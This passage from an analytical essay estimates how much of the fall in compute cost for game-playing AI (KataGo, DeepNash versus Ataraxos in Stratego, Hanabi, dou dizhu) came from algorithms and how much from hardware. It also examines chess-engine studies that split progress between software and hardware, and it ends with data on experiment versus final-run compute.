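Wu kept the run going for 157 days on up to 46 GPUs, although it had already produced a program of the same strength with less compute. It used about 18 GPU-years, 13 times as much as the 2019 run but a quarter of ELF's total. Its best network was rated about 1,010 Elo points above the best from 2019. That network was twice as deep, and so slower to run, but one with the same depth as the 2019 network still gained 737 points. These ratings come mostly from games between KataGo networks, and the project warns that the differences may not carry over exactly to other opponents.

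Some of the gain reduced the computation needed for play. A network with 10 blocks (groups of layers) from the 2020 run came within 30 rating points of the best 15-block network from 2019. By Wu's measure, each evaluation by the smaller network takes less than a third as much computation.

Volunteers have continued KataGo's training since November 2020. By June 2026, according to KataGo's statistics, 1,408 people had contributed 95 million games, about 23 times as many as the June 2019 run generated. The project doesn't publish the total computing used. At the 2019 run's average of about 10 GPU-seconds per game, 95 million games would take around 32 V100-years. The newer networks are larger and slower, so the true total is probably well above that and may exceed ELF's 74 V100-years.

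In March 2026, KataGo released a network that a contributor known as hzy had trained, with sponsorship from the company ZhiziGo, using a new optimizer, the rule that determines how each batch of examples changes a network's weights. A larger network from hzy and ZhiziGo came out in April, and by June a version of it had the highest reliable rating. KataGo rates its networks on equal numbers of positions searched, which again favours large ones. The project estimates that doubling a network's speed adds 150 to 250 rating points, so a smaller network may play just as well on a home computer.

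The March network's name suggests that it was trained with Muon, a recent alternative to the standard optimizers. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of katagomo* gives a hint of Muon's value. It describes a version of KataGo for the board game Pente, which trained for about 8 days of computing on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Retraining a network with Muon afterwards produced one 50 points stronger, which means a win rate of about 57% against its predecessor. That gain is useful but small compared with the 737 points of the 2020 run, and the release notes don't separate the optimizer's effect from other changes.

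The March network learned mostly from games that the KataGo project had already published, so its developer could skip most of the self-play, the expensive part of training. The cost of the retraining alone would look very low, but only because volunteers had paid to generate the games over the previous five years.

KataGo's efficiency gains lowered the cost of training in 2019 and afterwards mostly made the program stronger. The project has reported no full run from scratch since 2020, so it is unknown how much the newer optimizer and network designs would reduce the cost of reaching ELF's strength. Experiments continue, and NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.5* lists early support for training Transformers in place of the older type of network.

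## Stratego: from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In 2025 Ataraxos, a program that cost less than $8,000 to train, beat the most successful player in the history of the board game Stratego. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built it at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and other universities, and they report the cost in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They estimate that DeepNash, a weaker program from DeepMind, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices.

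Hardware explains more of the fall in cost in Stratego than in poker or Go, probably between 20% and 30%, because DeepNash and Ataraxos used different generations of chips. In poker, Libratus and Pluribus trained on the same supercomputer, and in Go, ELF and KataGo trained on the same model of chip. Better use of each self-play game explains more than half of the fall in Stratego.

### Forty hidden pieces

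Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10-by-10 board. Most pieces have a rank. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 10^33 ways, too many for any computer to keep a separate probability for each. A poker program can do this in Texas hold'em, where an opponent holds one of 1,326 two-card hands.

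Players also learn the information slowly. Bombs and flags can't move, so a piece that moves must be something else, and one that runs from a known colonel is probably weaker than a colonel. Good players bluff because they know opponents reason this way. Games are also long. Ataraxos's training games averaged almost 1,300 moves, counting both sides.

### DeepNash

Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built DeepNash without search because they thought searching ahead would not scale to a game with this much hidden information. A neural network assigns a probability to each move in a given position, and the program picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

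Self-play can cycle through the same strategies in games like Stratego. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often learns to play paper against its copy, then scissors, then rock again. Each change improves its play against the latest opponent, but the program never settles on an even mix.

DeepNash avoids this by using Regularised Nash Dynamics. Training penalises the program for straying from a reference strategy, so its play converges on a stable strategy. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Each repetition brings the program closer to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

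DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games, using 1,024 of Google's TPU nodes. It won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022, and the announcement said that Stratego "has now been mastered". But Sokota and colleagues point out that most serious players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a program might repeat.

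The builders of a rival program have an interest in a low estimate of DeepNash's strength, but later games support their estimate. DeepNash was strong but not superhuman. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos also learns by self-play and also uses a penalty to prevent cycling. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Training repeats a short loop about 42,000 times:

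1. The 16 chips advance 24,576 games by 202 moves each, which gives about 5 million positions.
2. The program estimates each move's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went than the network had expected.
3. It discards at least three-quarters of the moves, keeping those with the largest advantages in either direction.
4. It adjusts the network to make the good moves it kept more likely and the bad ones less likely.

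In simplified form, the last step tries to increase

r × δ − 0.1 × D(new, old) − α × D(new, random)

Here δ is a move's advantage, and r is its new probability divided by its old one. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term discourages large changes in a single round. The third keeps the program's play from becoming too predictable by penalising distance from a strategy that picks a piece at random and then moves it at random. The program also gets no credit for moving a probability more than 20% from its old value.

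The strength of the last penalty, α, equals 0.05/t^0.3 in round t, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 by the end of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, stays constant for about 2,300 rounds and then falls 20-fold. The program therefore makes large adjustments early, while a strong penalty keeps its play varied, and small adjustments later, when the penalty is weak.

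Sokota and colleagues compare this varied play to a reserve of energy. If the penalty falls too slowly, the program never develops its full strength. If it falls too fast, the program improves quickly at first but becomes predictable and stops learning.

DeepNash relied on an algorithm designed around game theory, while Ataraxos uses mostly standard learning tools with carefully chosen settings. MIT News reported in June 2026 that, in related work, some of the same researchers found that general-purpose algorithms sometimes beat specialised ones in games with hidden information. If that holds widely, part of DeepNash's cost may have come from the field's assumption that ordinary methods would fail.

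### Guessing the pieces and searching

Ataraxos does search during play, and a third network makes this possible. This belief network uses what a player can see to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. The program can then sample a manageable number of plausible arrangements instead of listing them all.

From those arrangements it plays out 1,000 short continuations, each 40 moves long, and averages the network's estimates of the positions they reach. It then shifts its probabilities towards moves with higher averages, while staying fairly close to the network's original probabilities, rather than simply picking the move with the highest average. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 20% and another 80%, but the search rates the first higher by 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With Ataraxos's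 settings, the first move's probability rises to about 73%.

Staying close to the network is essential, as tests of different versions showed:

| How Ataraxos chose its moves | Seconds per move on one H100 | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Short search (200 continuations of 10 moves) | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Full search, assuming the opponent had played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
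| Full search, without staying close to the network | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search adds 123 points, so the program wins about two-thirds of games against the network alone. The learned guesses seem to provide more than half of that gain, though the margins of error overlap. Without the restraint, search made the program far weaker than using no search, because it exploited quirks of the network's play that other opponents don't share.

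### Fifteen wins and one loss

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games.

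Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. Nature published the work in autumn 2026, and *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, covered it on 1 October.

Beating one opponent, even the best available, is limited evidence that a program is superhuman. Results in Barrage, a quicker version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, strengthen the case. A version of Ataraxos trained for Barrage, playing without search, won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. With search, it then beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws.

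### Checking the two bills

Training the networks that arrange and move the pieces took a week on 16 H100s, or 2,688 chip hours. Training the belief network took another four days on 4 H100s, or 384 chip hours. The total of 3,072 chip hours would cost between $6,100 and $7,700 at $2 to $2.50 an hour, or about $8,400 at the October 2026 rate of $2.74.

Cheaper training did not simply shift the cost to play. Searching every move in a game of 640 moves a side, about the average in self-play, would occupy one H100 for 13 minutes and cost about 56 cents at $2.50 an hour.

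DeepNash's training cost is much less certain. Its paper gives the number of TPU nodes, but the chip type (TPU v3) and training time (two to three months) come from what a DeepNash co-author remembered when Sokota and colleagues asked. Dividing DeepNash's estimated $3 million to $4.5 million by Ataraxos's $8,000 gives a ratio of 375 to 563, which Sokota and colleagues round to 500.

The estimate assumes a price of about $2 per node per hour, close to Google's list price for a single TPU v3 chip. Google has often rented these chips on boards of four. If each of DeepNash's nodes was a full board, the bill would be four times as large and the ratio would be about 2,000.

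### Dividing the 500-fold fall

Ataraxos used about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash and a hundredth as many training examples (positions the network learns from). How much of the saving came from sample efficiency depends on which of these determines the cost. If cost scales with games, sample efficiency cut it by a factor of 30 and everything else by a factor of about 17, so sample efficiency accounts for 55% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. If cost scales with examples, the factors are 100 and 5, and sample efficiency accounts for 74%.

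The two ratios differ mainly because Ataraxos discards most of its moves. It played 208 billion positions but learned from only about 50 billion, while DeepNash learned from 5 to 10 trillion. If Ataraxos had learned from every position it played, the ratio for examples would have been between 24 and 48, similar to the ratio for games. Discarding moves reduces the computation needed for training but not for playing, so the factor of 100 overstates the saving in total computation.

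A rough count of that work gives a figure in between. Choosing a move takes one pass through the network, and learning from a move takes about three times as much computation. Ataraxos therefore needed the equivalent of 358 billion passes, 208 billion for play and 150 billion for learning. If DeepNash learned once from each position it played, its 5 trillion examples would have taken the equivalent of 20 trillion passes, or 56 times as many. Sample efficiency would then account for 65% of the fall. This count assumes that a pass takes the same amount of computation in both networks, so the remaining 35% includes the effect of any difference in network size.

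Pricing both runs in 2025 doesn't remove the effect of better hardware, because a dollar spent on H100s buys more computing than a dollar spent on TPU v3s. By their makers' specifications, a TPU v3 chip performs up to 123 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 about 990 trillion. At the prices in the comparison, the H100 delivers about 6 times as many operations per dollar. Small networks rarely use a chip's full speed, so the practical advantage may be smaller. In the long-run trend, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which would make it 3 times lower over the four years between the two chips' releases.

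The table divides the 500-fold fall using both hardware factors. The remainder covers implementation, including simulator speed, and any difference in network size.

| Measure of sample efficiency | Sample efficiency | Hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 30× (55%) | 3× (18%) | 5.6× (28%) |
| Self-play games | 30× (55%) | 6× (29%) | 2.8× (16%) |
| Estimated network passes | 56× (65%) | 3× (18%) | 3.0× (18%) |
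| Estimated network passes | 56× (65%) | 6× (29%) | 1.5× (6%) |
| Training examples | 100× (74%) | 3× (18%) | 1.7× (8%) |
| Training examples | 100× (74%) | 6× (29%) | 0.8× (−3%) |

The negative figure would mean that Ataraxos used slightly more computing per example than DeepNash did. That is possible, since Ataraxos played about four positions for each one it learned from. The middle rows are the most plausible, but they rest on assumptions about DeepNash's training that nobody can now check. If DeepNash's nodes were boards of four chips, the extra factor of 4 would all count toward the remainder, and sample efficiency's share would fall to between 45% and 61%.

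### Where a fast simulator belongs

Self-play needs software that applies the rules and updates the board. Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs on the same GPUs as the networks and designed it for about 10 million board updates a second. It also saves memory by reconstructing old positions when training needs them instead of storing them. They say the project would not have been feasible on modest university machines without this.

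A faster simulator plays more games in the same time on the same chip, but the program still needs as many games to learn. Like Li and Huang's faster poker code, it counts toward the algorithmic share by default, since the hardware is no cheaper. For a forecast, it is better to keep this gain separate, because rewriting slow software can bring a large gain once, but further speedups help little when simulation takes up little of the total time.

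Ataraxos seems to have reached that point. At 10 million updates a second, simulating all 208 billion moves would take less than six hours of a week-long run. Running and training the networks took nearly all the remaining time, so doubling the simulator's speed again would hardly have reduced the cost.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes a more extreme case. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. A simulator that ran 10,000 times as fast let the developers train on 260 billion time steps. Their program reached first place on the two-player ranking, and it won 199 games and lost 70 against the top two humans. Training did not become 10,000 times cheaper, because the network still had to choose every move. If simulation had taken 90% of the original running time, even an infinitely fast simulator would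 have cut the total time only tenfold.

Other improvements are just as hard to classify. Discarding moves with small advantages made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and helped the program learn more from the same number of games. Sokota and colleagues found this puzzling and think it deserves more study. Storing numbers in 16 bits also sped up training, but only because the chip has circuits for 16-bit numbers.

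They did test what happened when they removed individual techniques. Fixing the learning rate, fixing the penalty and keeping all the moves each changed the results materially across three repeated runs. They measured playing strength after a given amount of training, but not how much longer each weakened version would need to catch up. Wu's tests of KataGo gave that figure for each technique, so the saving in Go can be broken down further than the saving in Stratego.

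### Unequal strength and no direct match

Ataraxos is clearly the stronger program. Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 and then lost heavily to Ataraxos. The ratio of 500 therefore compares a superhuman program with one below that level, and it probably understates how much cheaper it became to reach DeepNash's strength. Ataraxos must have passed that strength during its week of training, but nobody knows when.

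A match between DeepNash and Ataraxos could have settled this. Sokota and colleagues offered to build whatever was needed for one, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Older Stratego programs are too weak to be useful as common opponents, since Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each of the five it played.

DeepNash may also have been an inefficient baseline, as ELF was in Go. Its developers wanted to show that a program without search could play Stratego well, and they had a thousand TPU nodes available. A shorter run might have produced nearly the same strength, which would bring the ratio at equal strength back down. There is no published figure for either correction.

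### Hanabi and *dou dizhu*

The same methods worked in other games with hidden information. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. Sokota and colleagues achieved the best results so far in Hanabi with about a hundredth of the computing used before. For each number of players, they trained the main network for two days and the belief network for one day on a single L40, a cheaper Nvidia GPU. Those 72 GPU hours would cost $72 at an illustrative $1 an hour.

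They also reused the network designs of an earlier Hanabi program without changes, so smaller networks probably explain little of the saving. However, some of the playing strength comes from search during the game. The trained network alone achieved a perfect score in 27% of five-player games. That rose to 58% when all five players also searched, running 10,000 simulations for each decision.

For *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third, training took 224 H100 hours, or about $450 to $560 at the rates used for Stratego. The program beat the previous best one, PerfectDou, by a clear margin over 10,000 deals. PerfectDou has no matching cost figure, so this result can't be divided in the same way, but it suggests that the method's low cost isn't limited to Stratego. One team produced all these results and chose which games to report.

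## Chess: running old programs on new machines

Estimates of how much progress in computer chess came from hardware range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. They differ partly because new chess programs gain more from a fast machine than old ones do. The same effect weakens the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing on every machine, an assumption used to divide the fall in cost for the other games between algorithms and hardware prices.

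The chess studies measure strength against the compute used during play and exclude the compute used for training. This matters little for older programs, which needed hardly any training because people wrote their rules for judging positions by hand.

### Four combinations

The most direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run an old and a new program on an old and a new machine and measure all four combinations. This is rarely possible for other games, because the old programs are unavailable, no longer run or need a supercomputer. But several chess programs from the 1990s are free to download and still run on a modern PC. Testers can imitate a slow machine by limiting how many positions a program searches per move, so they don't need an old computer.

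Chess also has a common measure of strength, the same Elo scale as in Go and Stratego. It turns a rating lead of D points into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess program rated 200 Elo points above its opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and their size depends on which programs play each other. Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for over a decade, gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 when its developers played versions against each other, but 379 on a public list that compares many programs.

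### Why the order matters

Suppose the four combinations have these invented ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2300 |
| New program | 2500 | 3000 |

If the owner changes the program first, software adds 500 points and the new machine then adds another 500. If the owner buys the machine first, it adds only 300 and the software then adds 700. The total is 1,000 points either way, but software's share is 50% in one order and 70% in the other. The difference comes from an interaction, a gain that appears only when the new program runs on the new machine:

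3000 − 2500 − 2300 + 2000 = 200

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders:

software = (500 + 700) / 2 = 600

hardware = (500 + 300) / 2 = 400

In effect, the rule gives each factor half of the interaction. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the same rule in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to divide progress in image recognition. They point out that it is the only rule that combines certain attractive properties, such as treating the factors symmetrically and giving shares that add up to the total.

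The average removes the arbitrary choice of order, but no owner gains 600 points from the new program, which adds 500 on an old machine and 700 on a new one. Splitting the 200 extra points equally between programmers and chip makers is also only a convention, so the average doesn't settle who deserves them.

### Stockfish on a 1994 PC

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested a modern chess program at the speeds of older computers. Stockfish 8, from 2016, played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, which linked the results to known ratings. Hippke then used published benchmarks to match each speed to a year.

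Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, about that of the world champion Garry Kasparov, when the program ran at the speed of a 486 PC from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to search 200 million positions a second. Stockfish searches about 6,200 positions a second on a Pentium PC from 1995. Hippke concluded that better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power.

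The advantage was smaller at the speeds of even older PCs, because no program can do much with very little computing. Hippke also kept the memory constant, which favours Stockfish if a real 1994 machine would have had less. Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) and found different numbers but the same overall pattern.

### Old programs on modern PCs

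In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers.

Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was built for. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old program needs to match it. This result also includes gains from the new program's adaptation to fast machines.

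Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports such a test over a short period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In those years, good home processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. With that eightfold increase, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is 50% of the 379-point gap on the public rating list or 30% of the 631-point gap in the developers' own tests. Hippke therefore estimates that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the improvement.

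Measuring the gains in doublings of computing power instead of Elo gives a similar answer. Better software was worth five doublings and better hardware three, so hardware's share of the improvement is 3/8, or 38%. All the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

To cover a longer period, Hippke and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but its early versions can't communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a series that won the world computer championship in 1992. According to the comments under *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel and Stockfish 13 each had one processor core and 128 megabytes of memory on a rented Amazon server, with no stored opening moves or endgame tables.

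Rebel drew 18 of its 1,911 games against Stockfish and lost the rest, which put it 941 ± 63 points behind. Stockfish was rated 3630 at that speed, so Rebel's rating was 2689, up from 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. About 200 times as much computing had added only 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one. The margin of error puts that share between 17% and 28%, and there is further uncertainty because the 3630 and 2415 ratings come from different lists.

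That 23% is hardware's share when the machine changes first. The other order requires a rating for the new program on the old machine. Hippke's 2020 result for Stockfish 8 on a 1994 PC, about 2850, can serve as a rough substitute:

| | 1994 PC | 2020 PC |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

If the software changes first, it adds 435 points and hardware adds 780, which makes hardware's share 64%, compared with 23% if the hardware changes first. Averaging the two orders (the Shapley value) gives software 688 points (57%) and hardware 527 (43%). The interaction, which is the gain that requires both changes, is 506 points, over 40% of the total. These figures are approximate because they mix two versions of Stockfish. If the 2850 figure is off by up to 150 points in either direction, software's average share is between 50% and 63%.

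### The cost of a fixed strength

The training-cost comparisons for poker, Go and Stratego concern how much cheaper it became to reach a given strength. In chess, the same comparison can be made for the compute used during play, and as in Go, the result depends on the strength chosen.

Hippke later compared Fritz with Stockfish 8, and Christiano read two figures off the graphs. Stockfish's algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won, with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. Modern hardware would have cut that spending by far more than a factor of 1,000. If the two factors multiply, hardware's share of the fall is at least

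ln 1000 / (ln 1000 + ln 50) = 6.91 / 10.82 = 64%

At the strength of a 2015 program, software matters far more, because Fritz could hardly reach that level with any affordable amount of computing. The factor of 50 at the 1995 level took 21 years, or about 20% a year. The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, at a much higher level, took eight years, or 54% a year. The programs and periods differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the faster growth at the higher level fits Christiano's suspicion that much of the progress lies in using bigger computers well.

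Erdil and Besiroglu describe the same problem in image recognition. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with slightly more computing, so algorithms look unimportant. Old methods might need an arbitrarily large amount of computing to reach a hard target, which can make algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress. They calculate that the choice of target can change one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

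Of the other games, Stratego is the most likely to be affected by this problem, because its hardware and algorithm changed together and nobody knows how efficiently DeepNash's method would have run on an H100.

### Why new programs gain more from fast machines

Searching one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions a chess program must examine. Good programs limit this growth by discarding unpromising moves early. If an old program needs 6 times as much computing for each extra move of depth and a newer one needs only twice as much, a machine 200 times as fast lets the old program search about 3 moves deeper (6³ = 216) and the new one more than 7 (2⁷ = 128). The better method for discarding moves therefore makes a large difference on a fast machine but little on a slow one, where neither program searches far.

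Old programs also leave parts of a new machine idle. According to Hippke, almost all chess programs before about 1996 either could not use several processor cores or used them badly. Programmers then also designed for small memories, while modern programs keep large tables of positions they have already examined. Estimates differ on how much the memory matters. One commenter on Christiano's post called this kind of adaptation "quite a large component" of progress, but Hippke found that resizing the table changed Stockfish's rating by only a few Elo points.

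Every program gains less from each further doubling of speed. Hippke cites a test of the 2013 program Houdini 3, in which going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, and going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. Hippke fitted these results with a double logarithm:

rating from hardware = a + b × ln(log₁₀ computing)

If computing power grows by a steady percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The rating then grows as b × ln t, where t is the number of years since that logarithm was zero. Hardware therefore adds b/t points a year, which halves whenever t doubles. If software keeps adding the same number of points each year, its share of the gain rises, which is why Hippke argued against quoting any fixed percentage.

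### Estimates from rating histories

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used historical ratings to estimate how much hardware contributed to progress in chess. It found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. It attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware, but called the estimates "very noisy".

In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association accidentally ran something close to a controlled experiment. It moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. At almost the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took over the top of the list. A good part of the jump in the top rating came from Rybka, since the top ratings also jumped on two other lists that had kept their old hardware.

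Grace also criticised Levy and Newborn's 1991 estimate that a machine six times as fast lets a program search one level deeper, and that each extra level adds 200 rating points. At that rate, faster machines would explain all the progress from 1978 to 1989. Grace thought this implausible because it would mean better software had contributed nothing. Experiments in the 1970s had also found that an extra level added less once a program's rating passed 2000, about the strength of the best programs by 1980.

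Adamczewski (2022) gave hardware a larger share. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Adamczewski studied chess programs at a fixed clock speed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software, a share of about 67%. They summarize the study in one sentence and don't specify which programs or playing strengths the figure covers, so it is hard to tell whether it conflicts with Hippke's results or describes a different part of the same curve.

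The highest figure comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line:

rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

In chess, a tenfold increase in computing is associated with a rating 242 points higher. Computing accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to factors such as better algorithms. For Go, the same method gives 246 points per tenfold increase, but computing accounts for only 49% of the variation.

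| Source | What the estimate covers | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Hippke | Rebel 6 on a 1994 and a 2020 PC | 23% of the Elo gain |
| Hippke | Stockfish 3 and 13, PCs of 2013 and 2021 | 30–50% of the Elo gain |
| Grace | Four decades of rating lists | About 50% of the Elo gain |
| Christiano | Cost of playing at the 1995 champion's level | At least 64% of the fall, in logarithms |
| Adamczewski | Chess programs at a fixed clock speed | About 67% |
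| Thompson and colleagues | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 88% of the variation in ratings |

### Why the regression credits computing with so much

The 88% doesn't measure the same thing as the other figures, because the equation has no term for software quality, which improved over the same decades as hardware. If software and hardware had each added exactly 19 points every year, ratings and computing power would have risen together in a perfect line. The regression would then have attributed all 38 points a year and 100% of the variation to computing, even though half the gain came from software.

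Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Their hardware term therefore includes Christiano's third cause, software that adapts to bigger computers. The 88% figure is much too high as an estimate of what faster machines would have achieved with the old software.

The paper's measure of computing in chess is positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the chip. Making the code twice as fast doubles the count without new hardware, while examining each position more carefully lowers it, even if the program plays better. For Go, the measure is arithmetic operations per second, which is closer to a measure of hardware alone.

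The slope is less suspect than the 88% figure. At 242 points per tenfold increase, 200 times as much computing should add 557 points. That is twice what Rebel gained, but less than the roughly 780 points for Stockfish. A slope fitted to many generations of programs could reasonably fall between the two.

Two rising trends can seem related by coincidence, so Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in rating with changes in computing. For chess, the estimate dropped to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing accounted for only 3% of the variation. The typical error in that calculation exceeded 1,700 points, so it is weak evidence for any particular slope, but it also gives little support to the 88% figure. The Go result held up better, at 209 points per tenfold increase and 24% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues warn that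 this test is demanding because programmers may need time to exploit a new machine.

The case for a causal link between computing and chess ratings rests on engineers' direct tests of extra computing, and on the argument that teams would not have paid for enormous machines that didn't help. Deep Blue's designers, for instance, expected about 200 rating points from a tenfold gain in speed. This is good evidence that more computing improves play, but it doesn't show how much of the progress computing caused. Spending on chess machines also peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, while ratings have kept rising.

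Go's lower figure probably reflects sudden advances in method. In 2006, programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random continuations, and became much stronger. Before neural networks took over, Grace had attributed about half of Go progress to hardware. In the middle of the range, a program with twice the computing power beat its slower copy about 65% of the time. Neither study covers training, so neither would capture KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in training compute relative to ELF.

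### Neural evaluation moves the cost

Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has by default used a small neural network to evaluate positions. The network makes Stockfish stronger for the same computing per move, but some of the computing now happens beforehand, when the network is trained.

Both of Hippke's tests of old programs used Stockfish 13, so their software share includes gains from training, which cost its developers money. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 for the Fritz comparison to avoid this. A full account would add the cost of training. If training a network cost $10,000 and reduced the computing cost of a game from 2 cents to 1 cent, the savings would cover the training after a million games. That is worthwhile for a program that millions of people use, but for a single match against a champion, training would greatly increase the total cost, and a test that measured only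 the computing used during play would show only the savings.

Before neural networks, chess programmers similarly computed perfect play in advance for positions with few pieces and stored the results. The tables for up to seven pieces now fill 140 terabytes, but Hippke estimates that they add only about 50 Elo points. Christiano wanted to exclude any such stored knowledge that the old program's developers could not have afforded to compute.

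Neural programs also make the four-way test harder to complete. A commenter on Christiano's post said that Stockfish's network needs more memory than a 1997 PC had. If so, the new program couldn't run on the old machine. In Hippke's 2020 tests, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger network, reached a rating of about 3000 at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half as much computing.

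Chess programmers still disagree about how to classify the change. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), Blass quotes a forum member who asks whether using GPUs counts as a software or hardware jump and argues that neural networks would have mattered much less without them. The four-way test can't answer this question because it measures how well a program and a machine work together, not which made the other possible.

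No documented four-way test seems to have appeared since 2021. A forum member says in another post in *The future of computer chess* that a version of Stockfish from before the neural network was added "totally" crushes the 2005 program Fruit 2.1 with a thousandth of the thinking time. If so, software gained a factor of at least 1,000 in about 15 years, far more than hardware prices fell on the long-run trend. But the forum member gives no game results and calls the version Stockfish 15, which was released after the network was added.

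## Costs and causes that the split leaves out

A training price covers only the run that produced the finished program, not failed runs, tuning, salaries or the computing the program uses during play. Counting these costs for only one of two programs can change their cost ratio several-fold. Even counting every cost for both wouldn't explain why researchers found a cheaper method when they did.

### What a training price omits

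Experiments and evaluation took 13 million of Libratus's 25 million core hours, more than twice as many as computing its blueprint took. Pluribus's developers also ran experiments, but Brown and Sandholm report only the 12,400 core hours of its final run. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the unreported hours, using invented figures for them in its last two rows.

| What the bills include | Libratus (core hours) | Pluribus (core hours) | Ratio |
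|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only, for both | 6 million | 12,400 | 480 |
| Experiments for Libratus only | 19 million | 12,400 | 1,530 |
| Experiments for both, in the same proportion | 19 million | 39,000 | 480 |
| Experiments for both, if Pluribus's took 1 million | 19 million | 1.01 million | 19 |

If Pluribus's experiments took a million core hours, including them would raise hardware's share of the fall in cost from 10% to 19%, assuming the price of a core hour halved between the two programs.

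Other developers have also spent far more on experiments than on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings to estimate the split at two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compares them with OpenAI. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) lists 672 GPU hours for its final program and 2,878 for its other experiments.

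| Developer or program | Final training as a share of development computing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12% |
| Generals.io program, 2026 | 19% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 23% |
| Libratus, before its match | 32% |

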